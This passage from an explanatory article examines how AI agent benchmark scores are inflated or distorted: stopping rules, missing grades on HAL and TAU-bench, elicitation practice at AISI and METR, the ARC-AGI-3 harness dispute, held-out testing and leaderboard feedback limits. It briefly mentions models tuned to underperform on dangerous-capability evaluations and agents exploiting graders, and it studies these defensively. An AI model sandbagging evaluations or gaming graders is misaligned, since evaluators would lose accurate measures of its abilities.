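A team can also bias its score by choosing when to stop based on the results, even if it publishes every run. Suppose it stops after one run if the score is above the agent's true rate, and otherwise makes a second run and publishes the average. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, this rule raises the published score by about 0.3 points on average. Teams can avoid the problem by fixing the number of runs beforehand. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at that level of noise, detecting a 2-point difference between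 two agents takes about 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

*1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, ranks agents by their average over repeated runs and reports their best runs separately. An entry with more runs replaces one with fewer, even if its score is lower.

### A 13-point gap caused by missing grades

Counting rules can also make an agent look worse than it is. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compared general and specialised harnesses for nine models on TAU-bench's airline tasks. The general harness trailed by 13 points on the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing database records, so a reader might have concluded that general agents are much worse at customer service.

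*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traces the gap to the grading. TAU-bench grades a conversation only if the agent takes certain final actions, such as transferring the customer to a person, or if the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general harness often sent a closing message and exited before either happened. TAU-bench therefore graded only 51% of the general harness's conversations, compared with 98% of the specialised harness's, and HAL stored the ungraded ones as failures.

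Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and graded them under the benchmark's own rule, without running any agent again. The general harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, making the overall result a tie. In comparisons by model, it still trailed in seven of nine, down from eight, but most of the gaps were now small.

Part of the increase came from a lenient rule. If a task only requires the agent to look something up, TAU-bench passes any conversation that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent could pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. All 23 extra successes there were genuine, because the agent had made the required change.

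The correction is legitimate even though it raised a score. Liu selected conversations for grading because they lacked a grade, and treated both harnesses the same way. Liu also tested the method on conversations that already had grades, and it reproduced 97% of the results for the specialised harness and 84% for the general one. When it disagreed with the original grader on the general harness, it was nearly always stricter. The comparison with rivals would have been unfair if a developer had looked for missing grades only in its own agent's runs.

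Liu found three other kinds of error:

- HAL counted some model calls twice when calculating costs. It exactly doubled the cost of 70 of the 134 runs Liu checked, so one run listed at $149.98 had really cost $74.99. The $163 median cost of a run on SWE-bench Verified Mini, mentioned earlier, may therefore be too high.
- In 68% of 2,334 public airline records, HAL listed actions taken by the grader as if the agent had taken them. In 58 of these records, the agent had used no tools at all but appeared to have carried out the whole correct solution.
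- Regrading old runs on tau2-bench with newer software changed their scores. One announced correction moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the software didn't recognise a harness's name and rebuilt the test without some of its tools, which lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

HAL's maintainers reproduced the three errors on their leaderboard and added warnings within five weeks. They did not change the published scores or costs.

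### What benchmark papers disclose

Liu could find these errors because the leaderboards had released detailed records. In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, examined how much information benchmark papers provide. They covered eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static ones, such as sets of exam questions. For each of five kinds of information, a paper and its public code got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none:

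| Information | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified its environment precisely enough to guarantee that someone else would get the same software.

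A single auditor scored every paper in one pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second auditor might disagree on several scores. The cost scores seem inconsistent, since one static benchmark paper got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper reported its training time and got zero. Without the cost scores, the averages would be 0.47 and 0.71, so the gap doesn't depend on them. But twelve papers are a small sample, and how well a paper describes a benchmark doesn't show how well developers describe their leaderboard entries.

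### What a reader needs to recompute a score

To check a score or recalculate it under another counting rule, a reader needs:

- the benchmark version, the list of tasks and the version of the grader
- a record of every attempt the team started, including those it dropped or replaced, showing how the attempt ended, whether the grader ran and what grade it gave
- the rules for exclusions and reruns, and the reason for each one
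- the number of attempts per task and the method of combining them
- the number of full runs the team made and which of them the score includes

Even a short summary can help. Liu suggests printing beside each score the share of attempts that reached the grader. A reader who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have known something was wrong with HAL's comparison. In the example of 100 attempts, a reader told that 62 succeeded, 30 failed and 8 crashed could calculate the success rate with the crashes included (62%) or excluded (67.4%).

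To regrade the runs, readers also need the agents' submitted work or a full record of their actions. Masters and colleagues propose publishing such records with a list of everything each score leaves out. They acknowledge that a team could still report selectively by omitting an entire run.

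## When searching for the best setup is justified: the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

A complete record shows how long a team searched for a high score, but some people have good reason to search, because a weak setup makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model fails to break into a test computer because a bug in the harness cut off half of its instructions. A report of that failure could lead people to think the model is safer than it is. Anyone assessing a model's dangers or potential wants to know the most it can do, and has to try many setups to find out.

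The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) carries out this kind of search, called elicitation, in all the main areas of risk it studies. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line, and choosing the best of several answers. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have. The EU's code of practice for AI requires the companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects customers to use it.

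A more elaborate setup doesn't always make an agent perform better. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the research organisation METR compared two companies' own coding harnesses with the general ones it normally uses. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

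### METR's rules for a search

In 2024, METR published example guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a moderate amount of elicitation. The guidelines gave three reasons for trying to improve a model before testing it. Someone might steal or download the model and modify it. Users of a popular model will collectively try many approaches. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the evaluation's particular tasks while keeping most of its dangerous abilities.

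Evaluators following the guidelines have two sets of tasks. They use the development tasks to improve the prompts, tools and harness, and may also train the model further. They then score the agent on separate test tasks. What they do about a failure on the test tasks depends on its cause:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on almost any task | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
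| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave as a failure |
| Tradeoff: easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat as spurious, or leave as a failure after trying to fix it on the development tasks |

Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 test runs, and the evaluators judge that 12 of the failures were spurious. They can count those 12 as passes and report 62%. Rechecking only the failures pushes a score up, but METR accepts this because it wants to estimate what the model could do after someone had fixed the easy problems.

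METR is stricter about successes that look spurious. It says evaluators should alter and rerun such a task only if the code has a clear bug, or if a new trial with people shows that the task has become much easier. METR worries that a developer that wants its model to look safe could explain away the model's successes. On a commercial leaderboard, developers want high scores, so the same rules would let them explain away failures.

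The guidelines also include a check for overfitting. If the agent does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, evaluators should ideally also test a version less closely fitted to the development tasks. Finally, evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR had not yet run a full evaluation by this method, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

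The closest thing to a current version is the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. METR still chooses the harness and fixes spurious failures on a small development set. It then runs each task in a larger test set six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and restarts runs when its machines or the tasks break. METR also uses software and people to look for runs in which the agent exploited the grader, and several reviewers check the suspicious ones before it finalises the scores. Apparent successes therefore get more scrutiny than they did under the 2024 guidelines.

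METR's split between development and test tasks matters for the objection because a model's score on the tasks used to tune its setup can be higher than its true success rate on new tasks with that setup. The model's full ability is the highest true success rate it can reach on new tasks with any possible setup. Its true rate with one setup is a lower bound on that maximum, because a better setup may exist, but its score on the tuning tasks isn't a dependable lower bound. Someone who wants to know a model's full ability therefore has reason to search widely for a setup and to hold some tasks back from the search.

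### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The semi-private games are unpublished, but the foundation has to send them to companies' servers to run the models.

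The score depends on how many actions an agent takes, not counting thinking or running code. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the agent solved 60% of the games.

A person wouldn't usually get 100% either. At least two people completed every game, and the baseline comes from people who finished the level. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

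When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the official leaderboard gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and all the leading models scored below 1%. The foundation wanted to discount two kinds of tuning. The first is "task-specific" overfitting, where the builder knows the games being scored, and keeping those games hidden prevents it. Hiding them doesn't prevent the second kind, "domain-specific" overfitting, where the builder prepares for this kind of game in general, for example by training a model on thousands of imitations.

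### A harness built on three games

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, so it didn't have to keep every grid in view. This harness solved all three games in about as many actions as people need.

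The results on the other games were much less even. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

The Duke team says it had seen neither TR87 nor BP35 when it built its harness. The harness therefore carried over to one new game, scoring 97.1% on TR87, but not to the other, where it scored 0%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the usual, slightly wrong account, describing the 97.1% as a score on a known game and the 0% as a score on an unfamiliar one. The foundation also concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over from seen games to unseen ones.

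Two games chosen for their contrast are also weak evidence of how well the harness works on average. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the same Duke researchers report 50.2% on the public games for an agent that searches game records with Python. If that agent scored about 100% on the three games they had worked on, it averaged about 43% on the other 22. That would be a real gain on unfamiliar games, but much lower than its score on the familiar ones.

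### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official harness was holding back its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and its brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

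OpenAI reran the games with two changes. It kept Sol's private reasoning between moves, and it summarised old messages instead of deleting them, which it calls compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output tokens fell to about a sixth of the earlier number.

Both of those scores are for the 25 public games. Sol's official score, 7.8%, is for the semi-private ones. Comparing 7.8% with 38.3% would make a threefold gain look fivefold. The comparison in The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, has the same problem. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 30.2%, but Opus 5 was tested without OpenAI's two settings and on different games.

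OpenAI made the changes after studying Sol's failed attempts, so its result was exploratory. It also reported only the combined effect of the two settings. Still, OpenAI had little room to fit the settings to the games, because it already used both in ChatGPT and Codex and neither contains a hint about how to play. This was good reason to expect some improvement on hidden games too, although OpenAI couldn't show that with public ones.

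According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that official scores use a standard approach without any provider's special settings so that comparisons are fair.

### One model in two harnesses

The two settings got a better test in September, when the foundation ran OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort:

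| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

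The usually quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. With both harnesses at "max", the Provider Adapter scored about 36 points higher and cost almost $9,000 less. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because with 55 games the standard error of a score near 62.7% is at most about 6.5 points, and the Provider Adapter did much better at all six effort levels.

The Provider Adapter scores, however, span only 3.2 points, and the foundation bases each score on a single run, so there is no good evidence that "high" effort is really better than "max".

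OpenAI also changed Astra's score from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published launch post, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. These figures closely match the results at "max" and "high" effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the effort level with the best score. OpenAI disclosed that its launch tables used the best result at any effort level. The change is small here because scores were close to 100% at almost every setting.

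The press made a much bigger mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9%, scored with the Provider Adapter, to Sol's 7.8%, scored with the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage made this comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

The Next Web makes the opposite mistake in its headline by crediting the 99.9% to the harness and not the model. Sol had reached only 38.3% with similar settings, although that was on the public games. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness added 55 points, and moving Astra to the Provider Adapter at the same effort added another 36. The score approached 100% only with both the better model and the better memory.

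### Scores near 100% on public games

Some harness builders had reported near-perfect scores before Astra. In July 2026, three entries appeared on the ARC Prize community leaderboard with 100.0%, 99.9% and 99.0% on the public games, at a cost of $2,986, $654 and $400. At the time, the best official score on the hidden games was 30.2%.

In the 100.0% and 99.0% entries, a model writes a program that simulates the game. The agent checks the program against what has happened so far, then plans its moves in the simulation. This suits the scoring rule, because only moves in the real game count as actions. It may also be a good general way to learn an unfamiliar game.

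A public score can't show how general a harness is, because anyone can play the 25 public games, study recordings of people solving them, and rerun a harness while improving it. The foundation asks for general-purpose submissions but verifies the scores only in unusual cases.

The foundation demonstrated the problem with its own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness". It scores 95.3% on the public games, and its description reads "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a similar harness that scores 100% by replaying human solutions, which doesn't require a model to work anything out. A near-perfect public score could therefore come from a model that discovered every rule itself, one that only carried out a builder's instructions, or something in between.

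NVIDIA likewise says its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. The baseline matches the official score on semi-private games, which outside developers can't run. Unless the foundation ran AVO on those games, the 100% comes from other games, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

A contest on hidden games gives some idea of which setups work beyond the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three leading entries in June. The winning team let a small open model write and run Python code, and found that hand-crafted tools made it perform worse. The third-placed entrant had built a system that generated several possible actions and chose between them, but got the highest score with those extra steps switched off. They also found that tests on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard. These reports show why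 a developer shouldn't rely on the public games to choose a harness, but they are entrants' impressions of their own systems and don't prove that simple harnesses are always better.

### What the testing policy controls

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* addresses several ways to search for a score. Official scores come from unpublished games, and companies must agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize labels each result with its harness. It bases each score on one run, which prevents anyone from publishing the best of several but makes the score depend partly on luck. When a company's model can't complete a reasoning level reliably, the foundation promises to say so and explain the omission.

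The policy also states that the evaluation is "not a development tool". This is meant to stop companies from using repeated tests to tune to the hidden games, but it works only if the foundation refuses requests for repeated tests.

The foundation also compares public and semi-private scores for outside submissions that seek verification. On ARC-AGI-3, the two scores must be within 15 percentage points of each other, so a harness that scores 100% on the public games must score at least 85% on the semi-private ones. The check is much weaker for low scores, since a harness that scores 14% on the public games and 0% on the semi-private ones would pass.

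The comparison also depends on whether the public or hidden games are harder, and the foundation's documents contradict each other on this. The technical report describes the public games as materially easier, while the testing policy describes them as harder and says scores should be higher on the hidden ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official harness, which fits the technical report better. One model's scores can't settle the question, but if the policy is wrong, an ordinary drop on harder games could be mistaken for overfitting.

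The foundation hasn't followed all of its own rules. Its policy caps the cost of each semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve runs in the Astra results, which the policy links to, cost more than that. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it means the published budget rule doesn't reliably describe how the foundation tested this model.

### Two different claims

The dispute involves two kinds of claim that need different evidence. An existence claim is that some setup lets a model solve certain tasks. A claim about typical performance is that a model with a particular setup will solve about a certain share of new tasks.

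One valid success can show that a model is capable of a task. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with one, so it could handle the game's grids and controls, and the format did not cause the 0%. But failing to find a working setup doesn't prove that none exists, so METR's evaluators declare only that they know of no easy way to do much better.

An existence claim about a model also requires the model to do the work being measured. The replay harness shows only that somebody knows how to win the public games, which is not evidence about the model. By contrast, when ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, it gave the model a place to run code, and Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for navigation, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. The knowledge of the game came from the model rather than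 the harness, though ARC Prize still describes the result as the combined performance of model and tools.

The right amount of help depends on what the evaluator wants to know. AISI points out that people who might misuse a model differ in their skill, knowledge and computing resources. A harness that contains an expert's solution overstates the danger from amateurs, while trying only one simple prompt will probably understate the danger from a well-funded government.

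Astra scored 98.6% with general settings, retaining reasoning and summarising old messages, which their designers chose without using the games in the test. The score is therefore evidence that Astra, with those settings, would typically do very well on other games of this kind. A near-perfect score from a harness fitted to the public games supports the narrower claim that those games can be solved.

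Even a score on hidden games doesn't show how well an agent would do at other tasks, because the company might have trained its model on many similar games. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 used their number code for colours in its reasoning without being told the code. The foundation reports no such sign for Astra. But Astra's huge gain on ARC-AGI-3 evidently didn't bring an equally large gain elsewhere. The Next Web notes that it scored 61 on a broad index of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced.

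### Which harness answers the question

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, defends the minimal harness. According to The Decoder, he argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to face a new task without special prompts or tools, since ordinary people can. A common interface also makes it easier to compare models from different companies. If each company supplied its own settings, a higher score might come from better settings rather than a better model.

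OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models as people use them. Its models learn to solve long tasks with their earlier reasoning available, and they keep that reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex. Deleting it during a test puts them at a disadvantage they wouldn't have in customers' use. The comparison with humans also supports OpenAI's argument, because a person playing the games remembers the plan behind the last move.

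An identical interface can therefore favour models whose developers trained them to write everything important in visible notes. But the ability to keep useful notes is also worth measuring, especially for work that must pass between different systems. With the Standard harness, readers can see what information Astra kept, but with the Provider Adapter much of it stays in hidden reasoning that only OpenAI can inspect.

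What counts as part of the model, rather than the harness, also changes over time. The foundation expects the best harness ideas to be built into commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. Its official tests already allow models to use tools behind a company's own interface, where evaluators can't see them. So even the Standard harness doesn't test the model alone, although it does stop outsiders from adding instructions for these games.

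The foundation now publishes both results with labels. Someone buying access to Astra through OpenAI's own interface should give more weight to the Provider Adapter score, because they can turn on the same settings. Someone comparing how models from several companies perform with the same minimal support should use the Standard scores. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should test beyond both harnesses, since a determined user could build another.

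## How to turn a leaderboard score into a test

A team can search for the best setup and also test it, but it has to do these in order and on different tasks. Suppose a team has spent a month improving a coding agent and believes that a new memory tool makes the agent better at repairing software. The agent's score on a public benchmark rose when the team added the tool, but the team kept the tool partly because the score rose. It could test its belief in six steps:

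1. State the claim and the result that would count against it. The team might claim that, with the same model and budget, the agent solves more repair tasks with the tool than without it, on software projects it has never seen. It will withdraw the claim unless the 95% interval for the difference lies wholly above zero. Writing this down stops the team from switching later to whichever benchmark, category or measure came out well.
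2. Tune freely on development tasks. The team can try hundreds of prompts and read every failure. This may inflate the score on the development tasks, but those tasks won't count.
3. Freeze the configuration, including the exact model version, prompts, code, reasoning effort and budget. Otherwise the team could run several versions and report the best, as OpenAI did with reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra.
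4. Fix the number of attempts per task, the rules for exclusions and reruns, and the analysis. This prevents the team from choosing between pass@1 and pass@5, or deciding whether crashes count as failures, after seeing which choice helps.
5. Run the frozen agents once on held-out tasks. "Once" means one planned evaluation, which can include several attempts per task. This stops the team from repeating the evaluation until it gets a lucky result.
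6. Publish every run and the number of configurations tried. This stops the team from hiding failed tests. If it tests five useless changes, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 23% chance of at least one success to announce.

The held-out result doesn't need a correction for configurations that the team tried only on other tasks. Publishing how many configurations the team tried is still useful, because it lets readers judge how much of the development score came from searching.

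If the claim fails, the team can go back to tuning. But once the team has read the agent's failures on the held-out tasks, those tasks become development tasks, and the next test needs new ones.

### What to hold out

The right held-out tasks depend on how general the claim is. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues distinguish four levels of generality and recommend a different kind of held-out task for each. They also counted how many of 17 agent benchmarks had suitable ones:

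| What the agent should be able to do | What to hold out | Example | Benchmarks with suitable held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve one fixed kind of problem | New problems of the same kind | A new school maths question | 1 of 1 |
| Do one task as conditions change | Problems under changed conditions | Booking a flight after the website changes its layout | 3 of 6 |
| Do any task in one field | New kinds of task | An unfamiliar job on an unfamiliar website | 1 of 8 |
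| Work in any field | New fields | Robotics, for an agent developed on web tasks | 0 of 2 |

Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though the researchers gave credit to those whose makers just planned to add suitable tasks. Another 7 had no held-out tasks and no stated plan to add any. Many benchmark makers hadn't said how general their agents were meant to be, so the researchers sometimes had to guess.

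The main example is WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, solved 35.8% of the tasks, over 10 percentage points more than the next best. STeP's developers had written fixed routines for the benchmark's tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This shortcut would also work on new tasks about Reddit profiles, so exposing it requires testing the agent on a different website.

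The team with the memory tool made a claim about unseen software projects, so it has to hold out whole projects, because new bugs from familiar projects would be too easy a test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be, using results from PHMForge, a benchmark of industrial maintenance. The pass rate was 84.1% on tasks about bearings but 42.7% on tasks about motors, although the tasks had the same format. Replacing precise requests with the vaguer wording of machine operators lowered the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%.

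### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the agents with and without the memory tool get different results on 15% of tasks, and the tool's true benefit is 3 percentage points. Then 9% of all tasks are solved only by the agent with the tool, and 6% only by the agent without it. Both agents succeed or both fail on the remaining 85%, so those tasks don't help show which agent is better.

Let d be the share of tasks on which the agents disagree and δ the true difference between their success rates. With one attempt per task, and treating tasks as independent, the number of tasks needed is about

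n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Here n is 7.84 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,300 tasks. Smaller tests are much less likely to settle the question:

| Held-out tasks | Chance of detecting a 3-point difference | Difference the test would detect 80% of the time |
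|---|---|---|
| 89 (as many as in Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 11% | 11.0 points |
| 150 | 16% | 8.6 points |
| 500 (as many as in SWE-bench Verified) | 41% | 4.8 points |
| 1,300 | 80% | 3.0 points |

With 500 tasks, the agents would typically get different results on 75, with the better one solving 45 of those and the other solving 30. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

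A 500-task test also exaggerates the differences it detects. A lead is significant only if it is at least about 3.4 points, so when the true advantage is 3 points, any significant lead overstates it.

Running each task several times would reduce the disagreement that comes from luck, so fewer tasks would be needed. More would be needed if the tasks come in groups, such as many bugs from one project. A less ambitious claim needs fewer tasks. If an agent's true success rate is 60%, about 200 tasks give an 80% chance of showing that it solves more than half.

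### How limits on feedback protect hidden tasks

Many competitions let developers submit agents repeatedly to a hidden set of tasks. Each score reveals a little about the set, so organisers often cap the number of submissions. A cap has a limited effect on inflation from luck, because the selection effect grows slowly with the number of submissions. By the formula given earlier, cutting the number of equally good, independent submissions from 50 to 10 reduces the inflation of the best score by only about a third.

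Submission caps also depend on knowing who is submitting. The 2025 CODS AssetOpsBench challenge, a competition for industrial agents, allowed each team 50 attempts, but its website recorded submissions by account. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) found that 78 of the 149 registered teams listed more than one account on the site. They don't accuse these teams of evading the cap, since team members could each have their own account.

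Another approach is to limit what each submission reveals. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt proposed that organisers choose a margin and that the leaderboard show a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise it keeps showing the old score. The leaderboard also rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the leaderboard shows 70%. A version that scores 71.4% leaves the display at 70%, while one that scores 72.6% changes it to 72%.

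With a 2-point margin, the displayed score can rise only about 50 times, however many versions a developer submits. A developer who submits 1,000 versions will nearly always see the same score as before and learn very little about the hidden tasks. Blum and Hardt count the possible sequences of feedback, which are relatively few, and prove that the scores are unlikely to be far wrong in any of them.

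If a leaderboard shows every score, its error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, k. Under the Ladder, the worst-case error is proportional to at most

(log k / n)^(1/3)

where n is the number of test examples. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions could make the error ten times as large on an ordinary leaderboard, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 26%.

Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder in a simulated attack designed to inflate scores as much as possible. Ordinary feedback quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition with little overfitting, the Ladder and ordinary feedback produced nearly identical leaderboards.

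The Ladder has drawbacks for agent benchmarks. Its worst-case error shrinks with the cube root of the number of tasks, so halving the error takes eight times as many tasks, and the guarantee is weak for a benchmark with a few hundred tasks. It also hides real improvements smaller than the margin. It works less well if one developer has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

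### How scores and rankings changed on hidden tasks

The CODS challenge shows how poorly a small public test can predict a hidden one. All the teams used the same model, Llama 3 70B. In one track they could change only how the agent planned its work, and in the other only how it carried out a plan. They developed their agents with feedback from 11 public scenarios. The organisers then took each team's best public submission and ran it on 11 hidden scenarios about kinds of equipment that hadn't appeared before:

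| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Correlation between public and hidden ranks | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In the planning track, the public ranking predicted the hidden one fairly well, but scores fell by 11.3 points on average. Tuning to the public scenarios may explain some of this fall, and the unfamiliar equipment may also have been harder.

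In the execution track, the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The public leader fell from 72.7 to 45.5, while two teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6. With only 11 scenarios, this means the leader lost three scenarios and the other two teams each gained two. The average score hardly fell, so there is little sign that tuning had inflated the public scores. More likely, there were too few scenarios to rank the teams reliably.

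*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which has the same lead author, gives a 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation and calls the result only suggestive. It also proposes treating a correlation below 0.85 as evidence that rankings don't carry over to new tasks. That threshold is too strict for such small tests, because chance alone would probably keep the correlation below it even if nobody had tuned an agent.

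The competition's final ranking gave the public score 60% of the weight and the hidden score only 30%. A third measure was supposed to count for 10%, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. Setting the formula in advance prevents organisers from choosing a convenient one later, but they still need to check that it works as intended.

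Other results from 2026 are mixed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined programs that use language models to rewrite contest solutions repeatedly, keeping whatever raises the public score. On one problem, one program's solution gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another's lost 1,610 even though its public score had also risen. Across the ten problems studied, whether a solution overfitted depended more on the problem than on which program produced it.

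Choosing a model by its public leaderboard score can mean discarding the best one. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contestant's record from a Kaggle competition for tuning models. The submission with the best public score, 0.856, got only 0.832 on the private test, while the one with the best private score, 0.860, had a middling public score of 0.844.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), however, found no drop. Agents attempted one public case and one newly generated case from each of 41 families of electrical engineering problems, and every agent scored at least as well on the new cases. OpenAI's Codex, for example, averaged 0.973 on the public cases and 0.995 on the new ones. This is evidence against serious overfitting to the public cases. However, the new cases came from the same families, and the best agents scored too close to the maximum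 for the benchmark to separate them.

### Preregistration in practice

Some researchers have begun to preregister studies of language models, but anyone can run a released model in private before registering a "prediction" about it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes registering studies for a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers would develop their method on current models, publish the full plan with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the plan on the first qualifying model to come out.

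Thomas and colleagues tested this on two labelling tasks where they knew the right answers. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, so the researchers treated them all as human-written. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of daily food logs and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs.

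The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on up to 20 models. They counted a combination as producing a false finding if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the food logs. They then checked whether the same combination would also have misled the next model:

| | False findings | Did not recur with the next model |
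|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food logs | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

They also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Only one of the seven combinations that had misled the previous model also misled Grok.

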